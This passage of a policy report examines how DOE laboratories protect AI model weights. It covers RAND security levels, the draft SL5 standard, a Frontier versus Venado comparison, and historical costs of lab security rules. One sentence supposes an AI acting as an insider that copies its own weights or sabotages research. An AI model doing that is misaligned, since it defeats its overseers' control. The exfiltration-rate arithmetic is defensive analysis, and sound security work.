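DOE disputes few of the findings. It accepted 75 of the 79 new recommendations in fiscal 2024 and all 11 of KPMG's. Site officials mainly blamed delays on limited resources and more urgent weaknesses. DOE has updated its cybersecurity order and set up an office to collect security data from across the department, with dashboards due in October 2025. Future audits will have to consider the laboratory directives that DOE rewrote in August 2026.

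### No public audit of the models

By early December 2026, neither GAO nor the inspector general appeared to have published an audit of the Genesis Mission or of how laboratories protect model weights. The inspector general issued 27 reports between October 2025 and March 2026, and none of their titles mentions either subject.

The most relevant public audit, from December 2024, covers the use of AI in DOE's intelligence office. Its recommendations concern funding, staff training and reports to Congress (Smith, 2024, *Audit Suggests AI Funding Focus for DOE Intelligence*). A companion audit examined DOE's use of data analytics (FedScoop, *Watchdog says DOE needs to improve data analytics*). In December 2025, DOE's Office of Inspector General urged the department to set up a comprehensive framework for governing AI, including the laboratories' work. A DOE official replied that the department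 was writing a strategy that would cover security.

An audit of model weights would first need a list of the laboratories' models, where copies are kept and who can read them. DOE does not have a full inventory of its information systems, so it probably does not have such a list. The auditors would also have to test different equipment, because much of their current work supports the yearly audit of DOE's accounts, and their published examples are mostly office computers, servers and business software. A supercomputer centre has its own login systems and may be better or worse protected than the offices around it.

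The audits are even less informative about classified machines such as Venado. The inspector general's yearly evaluations cover only unclassified systems. GAO's 2022 study included computers used to design weapons, but it examined how the NNSA managed risk, not whether an intruder or an employee could get a file out.

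## How laboratory protections compare with proposed security levels for model weights

The auditors judged the laboratories by rules meant for federal computers in general. The think tank RAND (2024) proposed a scale of security levels specifically for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, has since drafted a standard for the scale's top level. Public evidence suggests that the classified computers at the weapons laboratories come much closer to that standard than the open supercomputers do, but that neither meets it.

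### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacity (OC) classes, OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time and money behind them. The table condenses RAND's definitions, as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
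| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion |

The OC3 figures describe the gangs. An insider has far less money and skill but starts with access. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

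RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine groups. They range from stolen passwords and outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts rated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. RAND generally assigned the defence against a method to the security level that corresponds to the least capable class of attacker that could feasibly use it. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

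The five security levels match the five attackers, and each level includes everything below it. SL1 and SL2 are mostly good ordinary practice, such as prompt software updates and two-step logins. The higher levels add measures designed for weights:

- **SL3** is for criminal gangs and insiders. Authorised people use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. The organisation keeps the files on dedicated machines, watches for unusual activity and has two independent layers of security.
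- **SL4** is for standard state operations. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the storage system. The weights stay encrypted even during use, except inside a protected part of the chip, a technique called confidential computing. There are four independent layers.
- **SL5** is for top-priority state operations. The weights are on a completely isolated network, everyone who enters is supervised, and protection matches the rules for Top Secret intelligence. There are eight layers.

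RAND considers a system at any level from SL1 to SL4 "likely" to stop the kind of attacker that level is meant to stop. For SL5, it says only that someone could plausibly claim this. In 2024, RAND thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and that organisations would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but not on the higher ones. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

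On this scale, ordinary projects on Oak Ridge's Frontier probably fall short of SL2 because users can send checkpoints to their own laptops. SL2 requires weights to stay on servers and off personal devices. Frontier also follows the government's moderate set of security controls, while SL4 requires the high set.

Venado, the classified machine at Los Alamos, is harder to assign to a security level. Its network is isolated, as SL5 requires, but Los Alamos has not published enough to show that the machine has every SL3 measure. RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so an air gap alone does not put Venado at SL5.

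### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the top level, SL5, would require in practice. The task force behind it wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief among its contributors. The task force mainly has in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be extremely valuable to a rival state even before release.

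The draft is an overlay of 43 controls, in ten families, on NIST SP 800-53, the federal catalogue of security controls that Frontier's moderate baseline also comes from. The overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds stricter instructions. For example, the catalogue requires an organisation to prevent data theft and test its defences, and the overlay adds a physical limit on the speed of outgoing data. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so an organisation could satisfy all 43 controls and still not reach SL5.

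The whole SL5 network is air-gapped and contains smaller areas called Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and the machines that train or run them. Researchers work in the wider network and send questions or approved code into an enclave. Each enclave must be at a single site. Any transfer too large for the enclave's speed limit must travel on encrypted physical media, much as OpenAI's o3 reached Los Alamos in locked briefcases.

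The buildings follow the government's physical security rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals and double-door entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another.

Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level can enter without an escort, and at least two must be present at all times.

**Machines.** Accelerators must run only signed code and keep the weights hidden even from the computer that controls them.

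To protect its supply chain, the organisation checks its suppliers, inspects hardware for tampering, and quarantines and screens incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet screen data reliably against a skilled attacker.

### The comparison

The table sorts all 43 controls into 14 groups and compares them with what is public about Frontier and Venado. The ratings are an unofficial interpretation of public documents. "Met" means the published practice achieves the main purpose, even if details such as the type of door differ. "Not publicly known" is provisional because the documents used for the ratings do not show whether a control is met, but DOE's rules or contracts may.

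| SL5 requirement | Controls | Open supercomputer (Frontier) | Classified system (Venado) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | 1 | Not met: users connect from outside | Met: air gap |
| Separate enclave for weights | 2 | Partly met: only CITADEL projects have their own file system | Not publicly known |
| Physical limit on outgoing data | 1 | Not met: the centre tunes its network for fast transfers | Partly met: reviewers check files that leave |
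| Protected links between sites, with encryption devices from two makers | 4 | Not met: files travel over shared research networks | Partly met: encrypted links, makers unpublished |
| Guarded space with controlled entry | 1 | Partly met: site guards | Met: guards, alarms and escorts |
| Two people to enter the space or handle weights | 2 | Not met: one user can copy a file | Not publicly known |
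| Shielding, and no wireless devices | 2 | Not publicly known | Partly met: phones stay outside |
| Vetting that matches each person's access | 3 | Partly met: identity checks, and record checks for some foreigners | Met: clearances and need to know |
| Insider-threat programme | 1 | Partly met: DOE's programme has gaps | Partly met: DOE's programme has gaps |
| Only approved, signed code near the weights | 2 | Not met: users run their own code | Partly met: staff scan imported software |
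| Accelerators that hide weights from their host computer | 6 | Not met: commercial chips fall short | Not met: commercial chips fall short |
| Tamper protection and hardware inspection | 6 | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| Checks on suppliers and developers | 7 | Not publicly known | Partly met: contractors must check subcontractors |
| Quarantine and screening of incoming data | 5 | Not met: users bring in data directly | Partly met: staff scan for ordinary malware |

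Frontier fully meets none of the 14 requirements and fails seven, as expected of a system DOE built to be open. Venado fully meets three and partly meets seven.

Venado's three strengths are the protections that a private company would find hardest to copy. The draft's vetting scheme for company staff imitates a government clearance but uses only records that a private employer can lawfully see. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough and suggest that companies may need the government's help. A weapons laboratory already has cleared staff, and a government official must approve each of its classified systems. Under the draft, a company's own security chief would certify its building.

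The science laboratories also have some strong physical protection, although guards do little against someone who logs in remotely. The DOE Office of Science's budget request for fiscal year 2027 describes guard forces for data centres that support the Genesis Mission and armed officers who protect a nuclear materials building at Oak Ridge.

### Why weights strain the classified system

Need-to-know rules work best when each document has few readers, but many people use the same model file. The Albuquerque Journal reported that OpenAI said up to 15,000 laboratory scientists would have access to its models on Venado. These scientists need the model's answers but not the file, so a limit on outgoing data could still protect the weights.

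If 750 of the 15,000 users are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second and four bytes (32 bits) per token, the total traffic is 750 × 50 × 32, or 1.2 million bits a second. If hardware capped the enclave's output at that speed, a thief using the entire connection would still need about five months to copy out a two-terabyte model.

The same cap would protect a smaller model much less. An attacker could extract a model with 70 billion weights, a 140-gigabyte file, in 11 days. AI agents are another difficulty because they produce far more text than a model answering people's questions, and so need a higher cap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving some capacity by removing the model's private reasoning from each answer before it leaves the enclave. Some of RAND's experts called such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate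 work.

**The chips are commercial products.** A processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the feature that isolates the memory holding the decrypted weights depends partly on the host computer's main processor, and makers of commercial chips generally do not promise protection against physical attacks. Venado's chips are a generation older. The draft also requires each accelerator to reject any firmware (the built-in software that controls it) that its manufacturer has not signed, so the laboratory must trust the manufacturer. The laboratory can't add the missing features later, because designers have to build them into the chip years before it goes on sale.

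**Vendors' staff need access.** The draft requires someone with top-level access to escort visiting technicians at all times. Los Alamos already escorts people who lack a clearance. An escort can stop a technician from taking a disk but may not recognise a harmful firmware change. On Frontier, some vendor staff already have full administrative control.

AI software changes constantly. RAND's SL3 requires very frequent updates, because attackers exploit known flaws, and SL4 adds a strict list of approved software. An organisation at the higher levels therefore has to test new versions quickly and thoroughly. The draft SL5 standard bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so an engineer couldn't log in to try out a fix. Experimental code would run elsewhere on the SL5 network, away from the weights. These restrictions are workable for a weapons laboratory when it runs a finished model and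 seldom changes it.

**Training needs trusted insiders.** Scientists who only ask a model questions don't need access to its weights, but engineers running its training must save checkpoints, restart from them and sometimes inspect the weights directly. The draft would require two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them a specially vetted custodian. If the system enforced this rule technically, it would stop a lone engineer from secretly copying a checkpoint. Judging by the inspector general's ratings for control of administrators' accounts, DOE's sites still fall short of this.

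The draft also treats the AI itself as a possible insider that might try to copy its own weights or sabotage research. Many of the same barriers would help, but the first version has no measures specifically for this threat.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

The knowledge of how to make model weights could leak even if a laboratory protected the weights themselves perfectly. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to cover algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

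Someone who steals a model's weights can use that model immediately. A stolen training method is useless without computers, data and engineers, but a well-equipped rival can apply it to every model it builds afterwards. A method may take only a few sentences to explain, so limiting outgoing data does not protect it. Employees can accidentally reveal it at a conference or a party.

The study lists 44 attack methods, six of which were not in the earlier report. The new ones include drawing out secrets in conversation, reading someone's screen over their shoulder, and exploiting what former employees know. The experts consulted for the study ranked human intelligence, meaning the recruitment or manipulation of people, as the most serious kind of threat.

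The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing the work so that few people know all of it. The study proposes five insight security levels, separate from the levels for weights. At the second, teams should share sensitive research only with people who need it. The third adds formal compartments. The fourth restricts foreign travel, requires staff to report relationships, and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At the fifth, nobody can work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff might have to live on site.

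Wartime Los Alamos had similar security. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that families arrived there under code names and children went to school behind fences. The Soviet Union still obtained details of the bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked there.

Today's weapons laboratories are better prepared for this problem than most AI companies because their staff already work with need-to-know rules and separate categories of weapons data. They are still vulnerable to it, as the Cox committee's story of the revealing analogy shows.

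Scientists at open laboratories present unfinished work, change employers and collaborate with universities, and the Genesis Mission encourages them to share more. That is fine for methods they intend to publish, but if a company brought a secret training method to an open laboratory, dozens of people might soon know enough to describe it. The experts from intelligence backgrounds mostly considered soundproof rooms and shielding essential for protection against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the cost.

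### The case for housing frontier models at the laboratories

The most developed proposal is Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo, who also led RAND's study of model weights, argues that AI companies will spend too little on security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and may fall behind if they spend more than their rivals. He wants the Defense Department or DOE to lead construction of SL5 data centres, which the government would own and run through partnerships similar to those at DOE's laboratories.

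Nevo would start by studying which existing sites might be suitable for conversion. The next step would be small prototypes that could run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, the prototypes could also house a model whose developer discovered only after training that it was too dangerous to keep on ordinary servers. Full-scale centres would follow and would cost tens of billions of dollars.

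Others argue more generally for government help. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that unreleased models matter most and that companies can't protect them alone. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* that AI companies could barely keep out amateurs, let alone China's Ministry of State Security. The companies have invested in security since then.

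Los Alamos National Laboratory wants the models for a different reason, which is that they are useful. Its staff had already worked with OpenAI on safety and on testing the reasoning of an earlier model, o1, and the laboratory expected to achieve more with such models on a classified system. That is a good reason to bring a copy of a model to the laboratory, but not to make the laboratory the model's main location.

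### The case against

Jacob Wentz supports partnerships between AI companies and the laboratories, but he describes their main dangers in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. AI work often takes place on a weapons laboratory's unclassified systems, which are less well protected than its classified ones. Every university or company that joins a shared platform also gives attackers another way in.

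His most original argument is that if Chinese hackers broke into a weapons laboratory to steal a commercial model, American officials might think the hackers were preparing to attack the nuclear arsenal and retaliate much more strongly than they would over a theft from a company. CSIS notes that fear of such a response could also deter some thieves. Either way, the government would be keeping a model that many spies want to steal near some of its most dangerous secrets.

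Moving AI development to the national laboratories would not fix hardware vulnerabilities. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) points out that American data centres depend on Chinese-made components, and says the country must solve this problem whether or not it launches a national AI project. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* recommends that DOE process sensitive data in isolated environments on American-made chips. This would reduce the dependence on foreign factories, but it would not rule out flaws in the chips' design.

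### What the comparison says about each case

The security case for the laboratories is strong only for their classified side. The weapons laboratories already have clearances, guarded rooms and separate networks, which are real advantages. The Frontier supercomputer has none of the three at the level SL5 requires, so moving an unreleased model from a well-defended company to an ordinary project on Frontier could easily make the model less secure. Nevo writes that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

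However, he would copy the laboratories' contract model, which has given operators only a weak financial reason to improve security. A new SL5 centre would need a contract that tied much more of the operator's income to security, and inspectors who understood AI systems.

Wentz's concern about insecure surroundings applies mainly to unclassified work, and DOE could largely avoid the problem by keeping sensitive models on classified systems. His escalation argument is harder to answer, because a break-in there would look most like nuclear spying. A separate site with its own network and no weapons work would reduce that risk, but DOE would lose some of the convenience of using existing buildings and staff.

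The SL5 Task Force plans to build a prototype data centre with AI companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the AI safety training programme MATS. If the prototype works, companies could keep their models in their own buildings instead of at a government site, and ask the government only for help with vetting and threat intelligence.

For now, the laboratories are best suited to running a finished model that its developer has decided not to sell. A classified system could hold the weights while cleared users queried the model through a restricted connection. The developer would also have to delete its own copies, including every late checkpoint, or protect them equally well, because a thief could target whichever copy was least protected.

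## What security rules cost in research

Stronger protection for model weights would take time and money away from the research that produces them. The laboratories have some experience of this trade-off. DOE and Congress imposed a series of rules around the time of the Wen Ho Lee case, and in 2004 Los Alamos stopped nearly all its work after staff reported two disks missing. Changes to how staff stored and recorded secret files gave the best value, while measures that applied to everyone, whatever they worked on, took the most time and money and did the least for security.

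### The rules of 1999 and 2000

In March 1999 DOE began using polygraphs, or lie detectors, to screen staff routinely, having previously used them only to investigate particular incidents. A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while the subject answers yes-or-no questions from an examiner, who treats an unusually strong reaction as a sign of lying. DOE tested about 800 people at first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Congress extended the programme to 13,000 that autumn and widened it again a year later, although Energy Secretary Bill Richardson thought 800 was enough. By 2003 the rules potentially covered more than 20,000 people.

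In November 1999 Los Alamos also stopped hiring foreign nationals. The moratorium extended to new visitors and collaborators, but Richardson could grant waivers and foreign scientists already at the laboratories could stay, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs*. Most of the scientists affected at Los Alamos did no classified work. The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) also weakened the case for the moratorium, reporting that the studies of recent espionage known to its committee had not traced any loss of secrets to foreign visitors or employees.

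The immediate effect on recruitment was small. Only three of the 56 applicants for postdoctoral posts at Los Alamos that December were foreign, according to Route Fifty's *Energy labs tighten up* (2000). This figure could understate the loss, because the moratorium may have deterred others from applying. AIP reported that DOE had lifted the moratorium by late 2000.

There is better evidence that morale fell. After the two hard drives went missing at Los Alamos in 2000, Richardson asked former senator Howard Baker and former congressman Lee Hamilton to review what had gone wrong. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000) concluded that recent events had "devastated morale and productivity" and had already made it harder to attract and keep good people. It also found that some staff could not run programs that took longer than the time between bathroom breaks,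 presumably because nobody could leave a classified computer unattended.

It is much less clear how many people left because of the rules. One employee told Baker and Hamilton that the laboratory had lost half its computing scientists in three years because of the emphasis on punishment, but the remark is anonymous and they give no supporting figures. Baker and Hamilton blamed the low morale on the Lee case, the wildfire and the criminal investigation of the missing drives. Laboratory leaders told Congress that August that they were losing staff, but they also blamed competition from industry and a decline in basic research, according to *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting* (Fleck, 2000). This was near the height of the internet boom, when computer scientists had plenty of other offers.

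Baker and Hamilton also thought the harsh treatment of mistakes was bad for security, because employees who feared prison for an error would hide it and managers would learn about fewer problems. They wanted DOE to drop its "zero tolerance" policy.

### The Hamre commission

In October 2000 Richardson set up the 19-member Commission on Science and Security, chaired by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, to study both subjects at all the laboratories. In May 2002 it reported that DOE had no department-wide method for deciding which assets most needed protection, so the department's security spending had "no underlying rationale" and did not account for the harm to science.

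Hamre wrote in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that DOE had applied many of its new measures to every laboratory, including those with few secrets. He compared sensitive work to a few islands in an ocean of unclassified science, and wanted DOE to guard the islands well and leave most of the ocean alone. Foreign students made up 19 per cent of total staff at the unclassified laboratories in 2000, up from 16 per cent in 1996. A hiring ban that affected few postdoctoral applicants at Los Alamos would have done far more damage at these laboratories.

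The commission recommended using polygraphs mainly for investigations. It also wanted laboratory directors to decide how much advance screening foreign visitors needed for unclassified work, and DOE to replace its paper-based security system with modern software. DOE said it had begun to carry out 39 of the 45 recommendations, according to AIP. The commission's summary does not estimate how much research was lost because of the rules, so its case rests mostly on the judgement of its members and the people they met.

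### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph programme is the easiest of these measures to assess with numbers. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review that DOE commissioned, uses an example in which ten of 10,000 employees are spies. The evidence suggests that real polygraph screening is less accurate than the test in the example. The examiner can choose how strong a reaction counts as a failure.

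| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

On the sensitive setting, the test catches 80 per cent of the spies but also fails 16 per cent of the innocent. Because almost everyone is innocent, investigators would have to look into 1,606 people to find eight spies, or about one in 200. On the strict setting, about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass.

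Few people failed DOE's polygraph test, so in practice it was closer to the strict setting. The National Research Council concluded that such a programme might deter some spies and lead others to confess, but would catch only a small proportion of the remaining spies. It also warned that managers who trusted the test too much might relax other precautions, and that skilled people might leave because they had received a false result or feared one.

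Counterintelligence specialists were more favourable to the polygraph. A panel that advised the House intelligence committee in 2000 called it an essential part of a wider programme, but accepted that its results were not definitive. In 2006 DOE stopped routinely screening people without a specific reason, apart from some random tests. It expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people over the following year or so, according to the Congressional Research Service. The change was a sensible compromise, since random tests keep some of the deterrent effect with far fewer false alarms.

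### The disks that never existed

On 7 July 2004 Los Alamos staff reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later a laser partly blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what had happened. On 16 July the director suspended all but critical work, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005).

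Investigators found that the two disks had never existed. The inventory contained numbers for them by mistake, and the employees responsible later falsified the records to hide it. The NNSA still considered the weaknesses serious enough to impose the largest fee cut in the laboratories' history. CBS News reported that the University of California received $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million fee.

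Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities at three levels of risk. The 341 low-risk activities, such as administration and unclassified computing, had all restarted by 18 August. Most moderate-risk work restarted between late August and November, and most high-risk work, including work with classified disks, followed between October and February. The shutdown officially ended on 27 May 2005, more than ten months after it began.

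Los Alamos scientists could do no classified computing for two months, although other laboratories could still use the supercomputers. The simulation programme missed three of its 13 milestones for the year. Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators, which are weapon components, because Los Alamos supplied one of the parts. Los Alamos also flew home several groups of visiting scientists who had come to use its powerful magnets. According to their managers, almost all the programmes had caught up by the autumn of 2005, partly by dropping less important tests and leaving less time to analyse results.

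Nobody knows exactly what the shutdown cost. Los Alamos estimated $121 million and the NNSA estimated up to $370 million. GAO explains the difference using a hypothetical team that costs $10,000 a day and spends 40 per cent of its time on low-risk work, 50 per cent on moderate-risk work and 10 per cent on high-risk work.

| Stage of the restart | Daily cost, Los Alamos method | Daily cost, NNSA method |
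|---|---|---|
| All work stopped | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk work restarted | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low- and moderate-risk work restarted | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Los Alamos had not recorded how people spent their time, so the NNSA counted a team as completely idle until its last activity restarted, which made the agency's estimate too high. The laboratory's own estimate was too low, partly because it left out most support costs, which would have raised it to about $155 million. The true cost was therefore probably between $155 million and $370 million, or four to ten weeks of the laboratory's spending at the time. The government paid nearly all of it, although the NNSA disputed $14.3 million.

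The money paid for some improvements. Staff found 3,477 safety and security problems, but only 430 needed fixing before work restarted. The laboratory could have fixed the rest while its scientists kept working. Security was only one reason for the shutdown, since accidents had been increasing for two years.

A narrower order the same month cost much less. On 23 July DOE told all its sites to stop work with the most sensitive classified disks and drives until they had counted them. Almost all the sites resumed within six weeks, and those outside Los Alamos reported a total cost of $13.2 million. Most of the sites' cost figures were estimates, and the other sites had fewer problems to fix than Los Alamos. Even so, stopping work with disks is a more proportionate response to a problem with disks than closing a laboratory.

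### Fewer disks to lose

Los Alamos had begun a better solution before the shutdown. In late 2003 it held more than 80,000 classified disks and other removable items. It moved much of the information to secure networks and destroyed the originals, which left about 35,000 items. During the shutdown it cut the number to 20,000 and put the remaining items in 20 central libraries run by security specialists. It planned to get below 5,000.

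This kind of control adds little work for researchers once the laboratory has built it. A scientist at a workstation without disk drives opens files over the classified network and has no disks to sign out, lock up or lose. Staff also have fewer items to count. The work may go faster than it did with disks.

Building such a system is expensive. Los Alamos spent $433 million on its classified computer network from 2001, according to a GAO review described in Lobsenz's *Despite Big Spending, Los Alamos Cyber Weaknesses Remain*. Only about a tenth of that went to the core cybersecurity programme, and much of the rest probably paid for computing the laboratory needed anyway. The benefit also depends on blocking other ways to remove data, and in 2006 Jessica Quintana still found a working USB port and a printer.

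Baker and Hamilton also suggested some measures that would have burdened researchers much less, such as encrypting drives, giving each one a bar code and making people sign them out of the vault. A sign-out log would have taken seconds to fill in and might have shown who last had the two drives that were found behind the photocopier.

### When a delay is worth the cost

Expensive rules can be worthwhile if they prevent a large enough loss. Suppose the theft of a secret would do $10 billion of damage. A measure that costs $155 million in lost work would pay for itself if it cut the chance of the theft by about 1.6 percentage points. A $1 million measure would need to cut the chance by only 0.01 points.

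The $10 billion figure is invented, and real ones are very hard to find, as the 1999 damage assessment of Chinese espionage showed. But the calculation is useful for comparing security measures, as the Hamre commission wanted DOE to do. It also shows why a rule that is right for a weapons vault can be wasteful for a climate laboratory, where a theft might do almost no damage.

According to Lab Manager, a later National Academies committee found that the weapons laboratories' safety and security systems no longer needed special attention, and recommended that the NNSA reduce the laboratories' administrative burdens. Its view of security looks optimistic beside GAO's 2023 findings on DOE's insider-threat programme. The committee may still have been right about the paperwork, since a laboratory can have too much of it and still lack enough working controls.

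### The 2026 directives and AI recruitment

DOE made a similar argument about paperwork when it rewrote its laboratory directives in August 2026. It reviewed its rules for day-to-day operations with laboratory leaders, and cited more than 30 years of outside recommendations to simplify those rules. It gave no estimate of the hours or money it expected to save.

At least two of the changes concern security: the new security order, and the removal from Fermilab's contract of the order on controlled unclassified information. If the new order keeps the old requirements, laboratories may simply have fewer documents to read, but if it does not, sensitive AI models at open laboratories could lose some protection.

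Foreign researchers faced stricter rules in the same period, including slower vetting and the ban at the weapons laboratories. The evidence on how such limits affect AI recruitment is mostly indirect and old. In 2002 the senior scientists known as Fellows at Los Alamos National Laboratory argued that major restrictions would damage its links with universities, where foreign nationals made up half the graduate students in crucial fields. The Fellows had an interest in open recruitment, but it is hard to dispute that excluding part of a small pool of specialists makes hiring more difficult.

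The effect today probably varies a lot between laboratories. Work that requires a Q clearance was already closed to nearly all foreign citizens, so the ban changes little for a team training a model on weapons data. At an open laboratory, a two-month wait may lead a good AI engineer to join a company instead. DOE could measure this by publishing how many candidates withdraw during vetting and how many it rejects.

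### What carries over to model training

Security controls that add little work for researchers carry over well to AI models. A computer can record every copy of a checkpoint automatically, which is less work for researchers than signing out a disk. Keeping unreleased weights on a few servers and blocking copies to laptops is the equivalent of removing disk drives from workstations. This would annoy a team about to publish its model, so DOE should require it only for models that need protection.

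Security rules that assume someone is sitting at the computer work poorly for AI training. A training run lasts for weeks, so the rule that kept Los Alamos scientists at their desks would make training impossible outside an alarmed room.

Like the polygraph, automatic monitoring of outgoing data at an open supercomputer centre would produce mostly false alarms, because thefts are rare and large transfers are common. But staff can check these alarms much more easily, by looking at the destination and telephoning the researcher. Investigators have no quick test that can clear an innocent person who fails a polygraph.

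A researcher who accidentally puts a checkpoint in a shared folder should report it within minutes, before anyone copies it. Baker and Hamilton's warning about zero tolerance applies here, because a researcher who expects to be fired or prosecuted may delete the file and hope nobody noticed.

Delay probably does more harm in AI than it did in weapons work. A two-month halt on a machine with 10,000 modern accelerators would waste enough computing for about 14 runs of the illustrative mixture-of-experts model described earlier. The team could resume an interrupted run from its last checkpoint, but its rivals would have made progress in the meantime. If the computing needed for a given level of performance still halves every eight months, a rival that started at the end of a ten-month shutdown would need less than half the computing that the same result required when the shutdown began.

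Rapid progress also makes stolen weights lose value faster than a stolen warhead design. Last year's best model may be worth little to a thief once others have published a better one, so strict controls may need to last only a year or two for general models, though not for those trained on weapons data. The laboratories have little experience with rules that expire. DOE could set a review date for each protected model when training begins, so that researchers are not left working under restrictions that no longer protect anything.
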